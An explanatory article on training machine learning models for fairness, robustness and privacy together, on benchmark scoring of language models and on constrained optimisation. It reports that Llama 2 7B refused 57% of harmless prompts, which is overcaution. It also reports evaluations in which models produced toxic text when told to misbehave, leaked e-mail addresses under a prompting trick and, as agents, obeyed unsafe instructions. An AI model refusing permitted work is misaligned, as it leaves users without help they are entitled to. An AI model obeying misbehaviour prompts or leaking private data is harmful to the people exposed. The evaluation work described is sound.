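# Training AI models for several trustworthiness objectives at once

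## What it means to train for trustworthiness

Training a machine learning model for trustworthiness means optimising it for properties such as fairness, robustness, privacy or harmlessness, as well as for performance on its task. A trustworthiness objective is any such property that can be measured. The common alternative is to train for accuracy alone and check the other properties after training.

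Lending illustrates the risk of training for accuracy alone, since a model can predict repayment well on average and still make most of its mistakes at one group's expense. On 10 July 2025, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the company had allegedly failed to reduce the risk that its AI underwriting models would harm non-white and non-citizen consumers. A law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025), adds that Earnest used the models to decide eligibility, loan terms and pricing. These remain allegations because the case ended in an agreed assurance instead of a court order.

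A hospital also has to worry that a model trained on electronic health records may memorise patient information and leak it, as *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) warns. Even a very small leak can do damage. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) points out that anyone who learns that a person's record was in a hospital's training data also learns that the person was once a patient there. And a classifier that reads ordinary scans well may fail on a scan that differs from them too slightly for a doctor to notice.

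### Loss, gradient and training step

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. Its loss measures how badly its outputs match the training examples, on average. The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when each parameter changes slightly. In one training step, a program draws a small random batch of examples, computes the average gradient on them and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this step until the loss is acceptably small. If a property isn't reflected in the data, the loss or the training step, it improves only by chance.

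### Fairness as a term in the loss

Fairness between groups has several competing definitions, and a developer has to pick one before there is anything to optimise. Write Ŷ = 1 for a positive decision (the applicant gets the loan), Y = 1 for a person who merits one (the applicant would repay), and G for the person's group, 0 or 1. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive decisions:

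|P(Ŷ = 1 given G = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 given G = 1)|

The equal opportunity gap is the same difference among people who merit a positive decision:

|P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1 and G = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1 and G = 1)|

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. An invented example illustrates their objections. Two groups have 100 applicants each, and 60 people in group 0 and 30 in group 1 would repay a loan. A lender with perfect foresight approves those 90 people. Its equal opportunity gap is zero and its demographic parity gap is 30 points, which it can close only by refusing good borrowers or lending to people who will default. A careless lender approves 30 good borrowers from group 0 and 30 people chosen at random from group 1. Its demographic parity gap is zero, but half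 of the creditworthy people in group 0 get a loan, compared with about 30% of those in group 1. Hardt and colleagues note that this pattern can arise without ill will when a lender has little training data on one group.

Equal opportunity has its own weakness, since it takes the recorded outcome as the measure of merit. Hardt and colleagues also concede that neither definition can separate some situations that people would judge quite differently, because both are built only from decisions, outcomes and group membership.

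The standard tool for either gap is an extra term in the loss. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, write the general form:

total loss = task loss + λ × fairness term

This is a fixed penalty, in which the developer chooses the weight λ in advance and the loss becomes a weighted sum. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training. In principle, a larger λ gives up more accuracy for a smaller gap. However, a weighted sum can fail to produce the trade-off the developer wants, as a later section explains.

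The gap cannot serve as the fairness term because it has no useful gradient. Suppose the model gives an applicant a repayment probability of 0.58 and the lender approves everyone above 0.5. A small change to a parameter may move the probability to 0.581, but the lender still approves the applicant, so the gap does not change. Training therefore needs a surrogate, a smooth quantity that stands in for the gap. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) contains a typical surrogate for demographic parity, which is the absolute difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities, computed on each batch without a threshold.

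A surrogate that compares average scores can be zero even when the two groups get different decisions. If everyone in group 0 scores 0.6, while half of group 1 scores 0.9 and the other half 0.3, both averages are 0.6, so the surrogate is zero and training has nothing left to correct. Yet at a threshold of 0.5, all of group 0 gets a loan and only half of group 1 does. Liu and colleagues compare the whole distribution of scores in the two groups, using a distance that is zero only when the distributions are identical, which would detect the difference in this example. They report smaller gaps on both definitions across four tabular datasets and one image dataset, with competitive accuracy. Their distance is still a surrogate, because two groups can have very different scores and the same share of people above the threshold.

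### Robustness through adversarial training

Robustness here means that small changes to an input do not change the model's answer. The usual way to get it is adversarial training, in which the model trains on inputs altered to make it err. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as one optimisation problem inside another:

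minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over u in U of L(θ, x + u, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, θ is the model's parameters, L is the loss and u is a change to the image. U is the set of changes the attacker can make. It might contain every change that shifts each pixel by at most 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

The inner part is a search for the small change that raises the loss most. The program starts from a random point in U, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, with the parameters held fixed, and moves each pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss. If the result lies outside U, the program moves it to the nearest point in U. It repeats this several times, each time from the new point. The outer part is an ordinary training step on the altered image with its original label. Adversarial training takes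 a lot of compute because every update to the model first requires this search.

If the loss is low for every change in U, no attack within U can succeed. This guarantee holds only if the inner search finds the worst change, and nobody can be sure that it does. Mądry and colleagues tested the search on five images, restarting it from 100,000 random points for each. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which makes it plausible that an attacker who relies on gradients would do no better. The guarantee does not cover changes outside U.

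Training a model to be robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models, published up to 2024, with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the most robust model scores 75.28% under a standard battery of attacks. The best model of Mądry and colleagues scored 46% under their strongest attacks. On unaltered photographs, the most robust model in *VanillaBench* scores 93.6%, while the best ordinary classifier scores 99.5%. Some of that gap may come from architecture rather than adversarial training, so Bunzel also matched robust models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related design. The robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes. About half of all the matches are approximate, but exact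 matches alone give gaps of 7.9 and 14.0 points, so the loss of accuracy does not look like an artefact of the matching.

### Privacy through clipped and noisy gradients

Differential privacy is a guarantee that one person's data barely changes the result of training. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the following version. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, let d and d′ be any two datasets that differ in a single record, and let O be any set of possible results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

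P(M(d) is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(d′) is in O) + δ

The privacy budget ε limits how much one record can affect the result, and δ is a small allowance for that limit to fail. Abadi and colleagues advise keeping δ below one divided by the number of records. Leaving δ aside, adding a person's record can make any given result at most about 11% more likely at ε = 0.1, and up to 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1.

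One might hope to train normally and add random noise to the finished parameters. Abadi and colleagues explain why this fails. There is in general no tight bound on how far the final parameters depend on one record, so the noise would have to cover the worst case, and noise of that size would destroy the model's usefulness. They intervene in each training step instead:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
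2. Clip it: if its length exceeds a bound C, scale it down to length C. A gradient of length 5 with C = 1 shrinks to a fifth of its size, and a gradient of length 0.8 stays as it is.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise whose standard deviation is σ × C, and divide by the batch size.
4. Move the parameters against this noisy average.

Clipping limits how much any one person's data can affect a training step, and noise hides the effect that remains. This method is usually called differentially private stochastic gradient descent.

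Each training step uses some of the privacy budget, so the total has to be tracked. Abadi and colleagues consider a run of 10,000 steps, each on about 1% of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001. The best earlier accounting method gives an ε of about 9.34, and theirs gives 1.26. Under the definition, this lowers the cap on one person's influence from a factor of more than 11,000 to a factor of about 3.5. The training is the same in both cases, and only the bound is tighter. Because a published ε is an upper bound, a high value may result from loose accounting or weak protection.

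### Why the objectives need joint treatment

Each of the three tools changes a different part of the training step. The fairness term changes the loss, adversarial training changes the inputs, and differential privacy changes the gradient, so they may appear easy to combine.

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) argues that this will not work. It reviews five aspects of trustworthiness: fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification (a model's ability to indicate how unsure it is). For all ten pairs of aspects, it gives examples of how improving each one can harm the other.

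Robustness can damage privacy. Song and colleagues tested six defences against altered inputs, including adversarial training, and found that all six made models more vulnerable to membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. The attacker's gain over guessing increased by up to 4.5 times on a set of face photographs, 3.5 times on CIFAR-10 and 2 times on pictures of clothing. The attack works better because a robust model has to give a steady answer throughout the region around each training example, which gives each example more influence on the model. One robust CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 99% of its training images and 87% of new ones, compared with 100% and 95% for its ordinary counterpart. A wider gap between the two accuracies makes it easier to tell training images from others.

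Training for privacy can in turn reduce robustness, though the evidence needs more careful interpretation. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained small networks on handwritten digits with and without the clipping and noise used for privacy, then attacked them with altered images. One attack that doesn't use gradients succeeded 19.1% of the time against an ordinary network and 95.3% of the time against a private one. (Cresswell mistakenly cites these figures as success rates for membership inference.) The 95.3% is an extreme case, because Boenisch and colleagues chose that network's settings to show how a network can falsely appear robust. Most of its gradients were zero and the rest were enormous, so attacks that follow gradients stalled. Against a private network with a lower clipping bound and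 less noise, the same gradient-free attack succeeded 21.6% of the time, barely more than against the ordinary network. When the attacker could make larger changes, the attack succeeded less often against this private network (70.9%) than against the ordinary one (83.2%). Most of the private networks were less robust than ordinary ones, but the size of the difference, and occasionally its direction, depended on the settings.

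Fairness and privacy also conflict. A fairness term makes a model fit a small group more closely, and Cresswell cites work in which the model then memorises that group's records more strongly and exposes them to membership inference. Clipping and noise, which protect privacy, tend to reduce accuracy most for small groups, as a later section explains. The two methods also cannot be combined without changes, because clipping requires a separate gradient for each person, while a gap between two group averages cannot be computed from one person's data.

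Cresswell states that the review looks for harms and leaves aside positive interactions. An example in each direction is good evidence that conflicts are common, but much weaker evidence about how large they are or whether a careful developer could avoid them. The digit experiments suggest that settings matter a great deal. Cresswell suggests treating every aspect as one dimension of a joint optimisation problem and looking for the best available combinations, but leaves this for future work.

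### Pareto-optimal models

There is some reason to think that such a search would find something. Vidal and Ferry (2026) stress in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that many real tasks have no single best model, because many models reach nearly the same accuracy while differing in fairness, robustness or privacy. A developer who chooses well among them may improve one of these properties while losing almost no accuracy. Other gains require giving something up. Terms from economics help distinguish these two kinds of gain, and four invented lending models can introduce those terms.

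| Model | Accuracy (higher is better) | Demographic parity gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 12 points |
| B | 88% | 5 points |
| C | 86% | 7 points |
| D | 84% | 2 points |

Model B is more accurate than C and has a smaller gap, so on these two metrics there is no reason to choose C. Models A, B and D are Pareto-optimal, meaning that for each of them, no available alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Together they form the Pareto front, the set of best available trade-offs. Moving from A to D lowers accuracy by six points and narrows the gap by ten. Deciding whether that trade-off is worthwhile requires judgments about lending and justice that can't be made from the table alone.

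Whether a model is Pareto-optimal depends on which other models are available. If someone trains a fifth model with 89% accuracy and a gap of 4 points, B is no longer Pareto-optimal, although B itself hasn't changed. It also depends on the number of objectives. If we add resistance to altered inputs as a third metric, and C scores best of the four on it, C becomes Pareto-optimal too, because no other model matches it on every metric. With many objectives, almost every model is the best at something, so being on the Pareto front is a weak recommendation.

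### Four points of action

Developers can act on these objectives before, during or after training. Fairness researchers call these approaches pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing (*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, 2025). The review *Trustworthy AI* (2021) extends the same idea to the whole life of a system, from data collection to monitoring. This section separates four points at which developers can act, because people often treat the last two as one.

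Before training, a lender can change the data, for instance by balancing the groups or giving some records more weight. The training method stays the same, but the lender learns how the change affected the gap between groups only after training a model.

In-training methods change the loss, the constraints or the updates while the lender trains the model. They include all the tools described above. Adversarial training also belongs here, even though it alters data, because it makes new alterations at each step against the current model. A constraint requires a measured quantity to stay within a stated limit, such as a gap of at most 5 points, whatever the gain elsewhere, whereas a fixed penalty always allows a larger gap if accuracy improves enough.

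After-the-fact correction adjusts the outputs or thresholds of a finished model without retraining it. Hardt and colleagues set a different approval threshold for each group, so that creditworthy people in each group have the same chance of a loan. Their method has the considerable practical advantage of working with whatever score the existing system produces, but the lender has to know each applicant's group when deciding. For robustness, Bunzel mentions filters that clean an input before classification and detectors that flag suspicious inputs. Correction can do little for privacy, since a new threshold does not remove a patient's record from the model's parameters.

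After-the-fact scoring measures several properties of a finished model without changing it. Bunzel's comparison of 186 models, for example, measures how much accuracy is lost in exchange for robustness, but it doesn't make any of the models more robust. Scores can guide a choice among A, B and D in the table, but a lender that needs a gap of 1 point will not find it in any of the four models.

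## Scoring finished language models: TrustLLM, DecodingTrust and preference sampling

Most organisations that use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, did not train it and cannot retrain it, so they can only choose among finished models. Researchers have built large sets of tests to help them choose. Two early sets, TrustLLM and DecodingTrust, also supplied the data for preference sampling, a method that turns many scores into one ranking.

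### Breaking trustworthiness into tests

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *TrustLLM*, name eight dimensions of trustworthiness: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. They tested 16 models on the first six, using more than 30 datasets, and left out the last two as too hard to benchmark. Each dimension is divided into narrower characteristics with their own tests, such as awareness and leakage for privacy. They measured awareness by asking models for private information and counting how often they refused. They measured leakage by trying to get models to reveal e-mail addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of one company's e-mails. Nearly all the models leaked something, according to the project's website, *A Comprehensive Study of Trustworthiness in Large Language Models*.

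*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides trustworthiness differently, into eight characteristics. Five are toxicity, stereotype bias, privacy, machine ethics and fairness. The other three are robustness to text altered to mislead the model (adversarial), to unfamiliar styles and topics (out-of-distribution), and to misleading examples in the prompt (adversarial demonstrations). Several of the tests were run both with ordinary instructions and with instructions to misbehave. In 25 attempts at each harmless prompt, GPT-4 produced at least one toxic continuation for 0.3% of the prompts with ordinary instructions and for all of them with instructions to misbehave.

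In one fairness test, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict whether people had high salaries, on a test set in which men and women were equally likely to have one. GPT-4 was more accurate (72.5% against 63.5%) but had a slightly larger demographic parity gap (21 points against 17).

DecodingTrust's main comparison uses versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March 2023, and TrustLLM's 16 models are about the same age, so these scores are too old to guide the choice of a model today. The categories have lasted better than the scores, and *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026), a study of small language models, still uses TrustLLM's dimensions.

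### The same models in a different order

A buyer with eight scores per model still needs a way to choose between models. The obvious method is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight reflecting its importance and adds the results. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025), a paper from the US research organisation MITRE, gives DecodingTrust scores for eight models. Three of these models are enough to show how much the choice depends on the weights. Higher scores are always better, so a high toxicity score means less toxic text.

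| Characteristic | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 47.0 | 41.0 | 80.0 |
| Stereotype bias | 87.0 | 77.0 | 97.6 |
| Adversarial robustness | 56.7 | 64.0 | 51.0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 73.6 | 87.6 | 75.7 |
| Robustness to adversarial demonstrations | 81.3 | 77.9 | 55.5 |
| Privacy | 70.1 | 66.1 | 97.4 |
| Machine ethics | 86.4 | 76.6 | 40.6 |
| Fairness | 77.6 | 63.7 | 100.0 |

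With equal weights, GPT-3.5 scores about 72.5 and GPT-4 about 69.2, while Llama 2 scores highest at 74.7. (Steinle prints slightly higher totals because the 12.5% weights appear there as 13% and add up to 104%.) If a buyer cares only about adversarial and out-of-distribution robustness, and weights them equally, GPT-4 scores 75.8 and GPT-3.5 about 65.2, which reverses their order, and Llama 2 drops to last of the three.

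If the other six characteristics share the remaining weight equally, GPT-4 overtakes GPT-3.5 when adversarial and out-of-distribution robustness together have about 42% of the total weight, and it overtakes Llama 2 at about 48%. Few buyers could say confidently whether they would give these two characteristics 40% or 50%, and Steinle notes that even experts find it very hard to state precise weights.

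The choice of characteristics matters as much as the weights. Llama 2 comes first under equal weights, but Huang and colleagues found that the 7B version refused 57% of harmless prompts. None of DecodingTrust's eight characteristics covers refusals of harmless prompts, so changing the weights would not reveal this problem.

### How preference sampling works

Steinle's answer to uncertain weights is to try a great many of them. The paper compares this to a hiring panel whose members have different priorities, where the manager picks the candidate with the most votes. Random weights take the place of the panel:

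1. Draw a random weight for each characteristic, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Calculate every model's weighted sum.
3. Give one vote to the model with the highest sum.
4. Repeat many times and report each model's share of the votes.

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random shares that add up to 1. The user sets one positive number for each characteristic. If every number is 1, all combinations of weights are equally likely. Raising one number favours that characteristic, and raising all of them together makes the draws vary less, which suits a more confident user. On the TrustLLM data, with every number at 1, GPT-4 ranks first in 44.8% of the draws. When the number for privacy rises to 2, Llama 2 ranks first most often, in 44.0% of the draws. This share rises to 87.4% at 5 and 99.3% at 10.

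The weighted sum has the same form as a training loss with fixed penalties. Changing the weights in a loss produces a different model, but changing them in this sum only changes how the finished models rank.

### What sampling adds to Pareto-optimality

Preference sampling picked out one model in every experiment that Steinle ran. This is a modest result, since a vote always has a winner unless there is a tie. On TrustLLM, GPT-4 won 44.8% of the draws, so other models won more than half.

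Discarding every model that was not Pareto-optimal cut the TrustLLM candidates from 21 to 11 and the DecodingTrust candidates from eight to seven. Steinle then sampled up to 100 million sets of weights, and only five of the 11 remaining TrustLLM models and four of the seven remaining DecodingTrust models scored highest with any of them.

RedPajama, a small open model in the DecodingTrust data, is Pareto-optimal but a poor choice for almost everyone. It scores 18.0 on toxicity, the worst of the eight models. It stays on the Pareto front because no other model matches it on every characteristic. On robustness to adversarial demonstrations, for example, it beats Llama 2 by 3 points and MPT, another small model, by 0.2. RedPajama can win a weighted sum, but only narrowly. With 45% of the weight on adversarial demonstrations and 55% on fairness, it finishes a tenth of a point ahead of MPT. Moving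 one percentage point of weight from fairness to toxicity is enough to make MPT the winner.

Some Pareto-optimal models cannot win under any weights, for a geometric reason that the next section explains. Steinle's expectation that every Pareto-optimal model will eventually win, given enough draws, is therefore not true in general.

Sampling is also biased against good all-rounders, which can get no votes because only first place in each draw counts. On the TrustLLM data, Baidu's ERNIE has the second-highest average of the 21 models but wins no draws. OpenAssistant, which is 17th by average, wins 9.8% of them, apparently because of its strong fairness score. Someone who wants one model for many purposes might reasonably prefer ERNIE. Steinle acknowledges that the method may penalise models that often come second, and leaves a better voting rule to future work.

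### Scores for newer models

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 121 language models on 46 tests in nine areas, including privacy, fairness, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards) and refusal of harmless requests. In its ranking, "GPT-5" means the smaller GPT-5 mini, "Claude-4.5" means Claude Haiku 4.5, and "Gemini 3" means a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. The last tests of these three models were in November and December 2025, so the ranking doesn't include the newest models.

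With equal weights, GPT-5 mini comes first with 81.8 out of 100, and the next three models are within two points of it. Deniz and colleagues also tried five other sets of weights, each for a different use. GPT-5 mini still leads for coding and content moderation, but Claude Haiku 4.5 leads for healthcare, Gemini 3 Flash for customer service and the older GPT-4o for research. GPT-4o is only 14th of the top 15 for coding. The researchers then drew 10,000 random sets of weights from a Dirichlet distribution, much as Steinle did. Eight models came first at least once, although the four leaders under equal weights together won 82% of the draws. The equal-weight ranking is therefore fairly useful for shortlisting models, but the best choice from the shortlist depends on the weights.

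*AgentAudit* (2026) covers some newer models and tests them as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Averaged over nine tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 scores 95.1, GPT-5 80.6, Sarvam 105B 57.6, Llama 3.3 70B 45.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 22.6. The low scores have different causes. Sarvam most often obeyed unsafe instructions, Llama more often failed to finish the task, and Gemini mainly made mistakes with its tools. A bank worried about fraud might mind Sarvam's failing far more than the other two, but Sarvam has the highest score of the three.

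### RAISE and the weight of one dimension

The same approach works for models that make predictions from tables of data. In *RAISE*, Nguyen and Do (2025) compared a multilayer perceptron (a plain stack of layers), a residual network (which adds shortcuts between layers) and a Transformer (the design behind most language models). They trained all three to similar predictive performance on data about credit risk, income and hospital readmission. They calculated 21 metrics and combined them into scores for explainability, fairness, robustness and sustainability, which here means using little computing power and emitting little carbon. The average of those four scores is the "Responsibility Score".

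On the credit data, the perceptron scores 0.84 overall, the residual network 0.75 and the Transformer 0.64, even though the three predict about equally well. Most of the Transformer's deficit comes from sustainability, where it scores 0.25 and the other two score above 0.96. Without that dimension, the Transformer rises to 0.77, just behind the perceptron's 0.79 and well ahead of the residual network's 0.67. A lender that doesn't count the computing a model requires as part of trustworthiness would therefore rank the Transformer second instead of last.

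Nguyen and Do conclude that the Transformer is the fairest of the three models, but it is clearly ahead only on the credit data, where it scores 0.94 and the others 0.90. On income the three score almost the same, and on hospital readmission the Transformer scores lowest, with 0.92 against 0.96 and 0.98. Three datasets are too few to treat fairness as a property of the architecture.

### Where scoring helps and where it stops

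Outsiders can score a model without the developer's cooperation. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's ordinary programming interface, without seeing the models' parameters or training data. Deniz and colleagues reached closed models in a similar way and left the providers' content filters on, because users encounter the models with those filters in place. Outsiders can therefore check a company's claims and compare rival products on the same tests. *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (2026) points out that benchmarks are better suited to such comparisons than to judging a single reply.

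However, a score reflects only the tests used to produce it. When Wang and colleagues gave the GPT models examples that included the domain of the target e-mail address (the part after the @ sign), the models revealed the right address up to 100 times as often. A tester who hadn't thought to try this would have given the same models a better privacy score. Differential privacy's guarantee covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, but a developer has to build it in during training.

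Published tests also become less reliable over time. *TrustLDM* (2026) warns that benchmarks with fixed questions are vulnerable to data leakage and ranking manipulation. Even without cheating, a metric can stop being useful once developers train models to score well on it, as a later section discusses.

The difference between two scores also doesn't show what caused it. Deniz and colleagues report that privacy fell by 21.7 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but the newer model is the mini version, so the drop may have as much to do with size as with generation. The same study has a cleaner comparison between two versions of one model. Llama 3.1 8B scores 56.9 on adversarial robustness, while a version trained further on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scores 2.6. The researchers attribute this drop to a training method that never corrects the model on its own outputs, and repairing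 the damage would take more training.

As with the invented lending models, scoring can't create a better trade-off than the candidates offer. A hospital might want a model that scores at least 80 on both toxicity and machine ethics in the DecodingTrust data, but Llama 2 is the only one of the eight that reaches 80 on toxicity, and it scores 40.6 on machine ethics. Steinle describes preference sampling as a tool for existing models. For building in trustworthiness during training, Steinle refers developers to methods that add constraints or optimise several objectives.

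## Constraints in place of fixed penalties: the Mila experiments

Suppose a lender needs a demographic parity gap of at most 5 points. Training with a fixed penalty doesn't include that limit, so the lender has to pick a weight, train a model, measure the gap and try another weight if the gap is too wide. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper from the Montréal AI research institute Mila, argues that this is the wrong default when the limit is a real requirement. It recommends writing the limit into the problem as a constraint and using a method that solves the constrained problem.

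### When the two problems agree

Let x stand for the model's parameters, f(x) for the task loss, g(x) for the quantity that needs a limit, and b for the limit. The constrained problem is:

minimise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ b

The fixed-penalty problem is:

minimise f(x) + λ × g(x), with λ chosen in advance

The constrained problem and the penalised sum have the same answer if f and g are convex and λ has the right value. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. For example, suppose f(x) = (x − 2)² and x must be at most 1. The best permitted value is x = 1. The penalised sum, (x − 2)² + λx, is lowest at x = 2 − λ/2, so a weight of λ = 2 gives the right answer. A weight of 1 gives x = 1.5, which breaks the limit, and a weight of 4 gives x = 0, which is stricter than necessary. Any other limit below 2 can also be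 met exactly with the right weight.

Neither condition holds in deep learning, because a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters and nobody knows the right weight before training.

### A problem that no fixed weight can solve

Ramirez and colleagues use a problem with a single variable to show what can go wrong. They adapted it from a blog post by Degrave and Korshunova, *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, which calls weighted sums of losses "a perilous area full of dicey pitfalls". With a limit of 0.5, the problem is:

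minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, for x from 0 to π/2

As x grows over this range, cos x falls and sin x rises. The best choice is therefore the largest x within the limit, x = 0.524, where cos x is 0.866.

With a fixed penalty, the function to minimise is cos x + λ sin x. For every weight λ, its graph curves downwards over this range, so its lowest point is at one of the two ends. Its value is 1 at the left end (x = 0) and λ at the right end (x = π/2). Any weight below 1 therefore gives x = π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. Any weight above 1 gives x = 0, which is well within the limit but makes cos x as large as it can be. At a weight of exactly 1, both ends are minima.

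In the bowl example, calculus gives 2 as the right weight. The same calculation gives 0.577 here, but at that weight x = 0.524 is the highest point in the range, and therefore the worst.

The shape of the Pareto front explains the failure. Plotting each x as the point (cos x, sin x) gives a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Lower is better on both axes, and every point is Pareto-optimal because lowering one value raises the other. Minimising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line outwards from (0, 0) until it touches the curve. The weights set the line's slope. Since the curve bulges away from (0, 0), the line touches one of the ends first, whatever its slope.

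For the same reason, some of the Pareto-optimal language models in Steinle's data never ranked first under any weights. For example, three models might score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 on two tests where higher is better. The third model is Pareto-optimal, but it can't rank first. If the weights add up to 1, its weighted score is always 4, while at least one of the other two scores 5 or more.

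Constrained optimization can reach the points that a weighted sum misses. As the limit on sin x rises from 0 to 1, the constrained solution moves along the whole quarter circle. Ramirez and colleagues add that a developer cannot easily check for such a bulge in advance, because that would require finding the trade-off curve near the limit, which means solving the constrained problem itself.

It is less clear how often large networks have fronts of this shape. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, prove that for classification, under mild conditions, the mismatch disappears if the class of models is rich enough. For any two models, the class has to include a third that follows one of them on some inputs and the other on the rest. These combinations remove the bulge from the front. For example, if two classifiers sat at the two ends of the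 quarter circle, a third that followed each of them on a suitable half of the inputs would score 0.5 on both measures, which beats the 0.866 and 0.5 of the best point on the curve.

Real networks only approximate such a class, though richer ones come closer. The proof also covers only averages over data, such as error rates, and assumes that training finds the best model for a given weight. Even so, it makes the cosine example look less typical of large classifiers than Ramirez and colleagues suggest. For those models, the better argument against fixed penalties is the effort it takes to find a weight that works.

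### How a multiplier finds the weight

The method that Ramirez and colleagues use to illustrate their case keeps the weighted sum but adjusts the weight during training. It starts from a function called the Lagrangian:

L(x, λ) = f(x) + λ × (g(x) − b)

The weight λ is now a multiplier. Training looks for the x that makes L small while moving λ, which may not go below zero, in the direction that makes L large. If the model breaks the limit, the bracket is positive and a growing λ can make L as large as it likes, so the only way to keep L small is to meet the limit. If the model meets the limit with room to spare, the largest L comes from λ = 0, and only the task loss remains. In practice, training proceeds as follows:

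1. Start with λ = 0, so that the model trains for its task alone.
2. Measure g(x) and subtract the limit b.
3. Multiply the difference by a small step size and add the result to λ. If λ is now negative, set it to zero.
4. Take an ordinary training step on f(x) + λ × g(x), using the new λ.
5. Return to step 2.

With a limit of 5 points and a step size of 0.01, a gap of 12 points raises the multiplier λ by 0.07, and a gap of 3 points lowers it by 0.02. λ does not change when the gap equals the limit. A fixed penalty is the special case where the step size is zero, so λ never changes.

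The measurement in step 2 does not need a gradient, so the developer can train on a smooth surrogate in step 4 and still update λ with the true gap between decisions. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) uses this method. It helps when the surrogate is only a rough guide to the true gap, because λ keeps rising until the true gap is small enough. It cannot help when the surrogate is already zero but the true gap is not, as in the earlier example where both groups had an average score of 0.6.

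### Repairing the Lagrangian

These updates also fail on the cosine problem. Even when λ has its correct value of 0.577, the answer x = 0.524 is the top of a hill, so every training step moves x downhill, away from it. If x drifts to the right, sin x exceeds the limit and λ starts to rise. λ is too large by the time it pushes x back, so x overshoots to the left. Ramirez and colleagues report that, depending on the limit, x either oscillates around the answer indefinitely or gets stuck at one end of the range. At the right end, the slope of sin x is zero, so even a very large λ cannot push x back.

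The augmented Lagrangian repairs this by adding a squared term with a coefficient k:

cos x + λ × (sin x − 0.5) + (k/2) × (sin x − 0.5)²

(For a limit of this kind, the full method replaces both added terms with a constant once x is well inside the limit.)

The second derivative gives the curvature, which is negative on a hill and positive in a valley. At x = 0.524 and λ = 0.577, the first two terms have a curvature of −cos x − λ sin x, or about −1.155. The squared term adds k × cos² x, or 0.75k. When k is above about 1.54, the total is positive, so the top of the hill becomes the bottom of a valley, and nearby training steps lead into it. When k is above about 4.62, the bottom of this valley is also the lowest point in the whole range.

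The squared term is zero at the answer, so it changes the curvature there without moving the answer. A squared penalty on violations alone, with no multiplier, would settle slightly beyond the limit, at a point where sin x is about 0.57 when k = 10. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such squared penalties from their criticism because the violation shrinks towards zero as k grows.

In their own test they used an equivalent device from engineering, a proportional-integral (PI) controller, which sets the multiplier from the current violation as well as the sum of past ones. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) develops this approach, in which the multiplier guides training towards the limit much as a thermostat brings a room to a set temperature. The controller matches the method with the squared term because that term pushes on x exactly as adding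 k × (current violation) to the multiplier would. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) proves the equivalence, but only for training that takes a single gradient step between multiplier updates, as deep learning usually does.

Ramirez and colleagues tried eight limits from 0.1 to 0.8, and after 1,000 steps x had reached the right answer for each. The starting point does not explain this result. Every run started at x = 0.5, which is close to the answer for a limit of 0.5, but the answers for the other limits range from 0.10 to 0.93.

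### What it costs to find a weight

The next experiment limits a model's size, which matters for a product that has to fit on a phone. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and wanted at most 50% of its weights to be active. They used bisection to find a suitable coefficient for a fixed penalty on the active share. They trained one model with a very small coefficient and one with a large coefficient, then repeatedly tried a value in between and kept the half of the range that contained the target.

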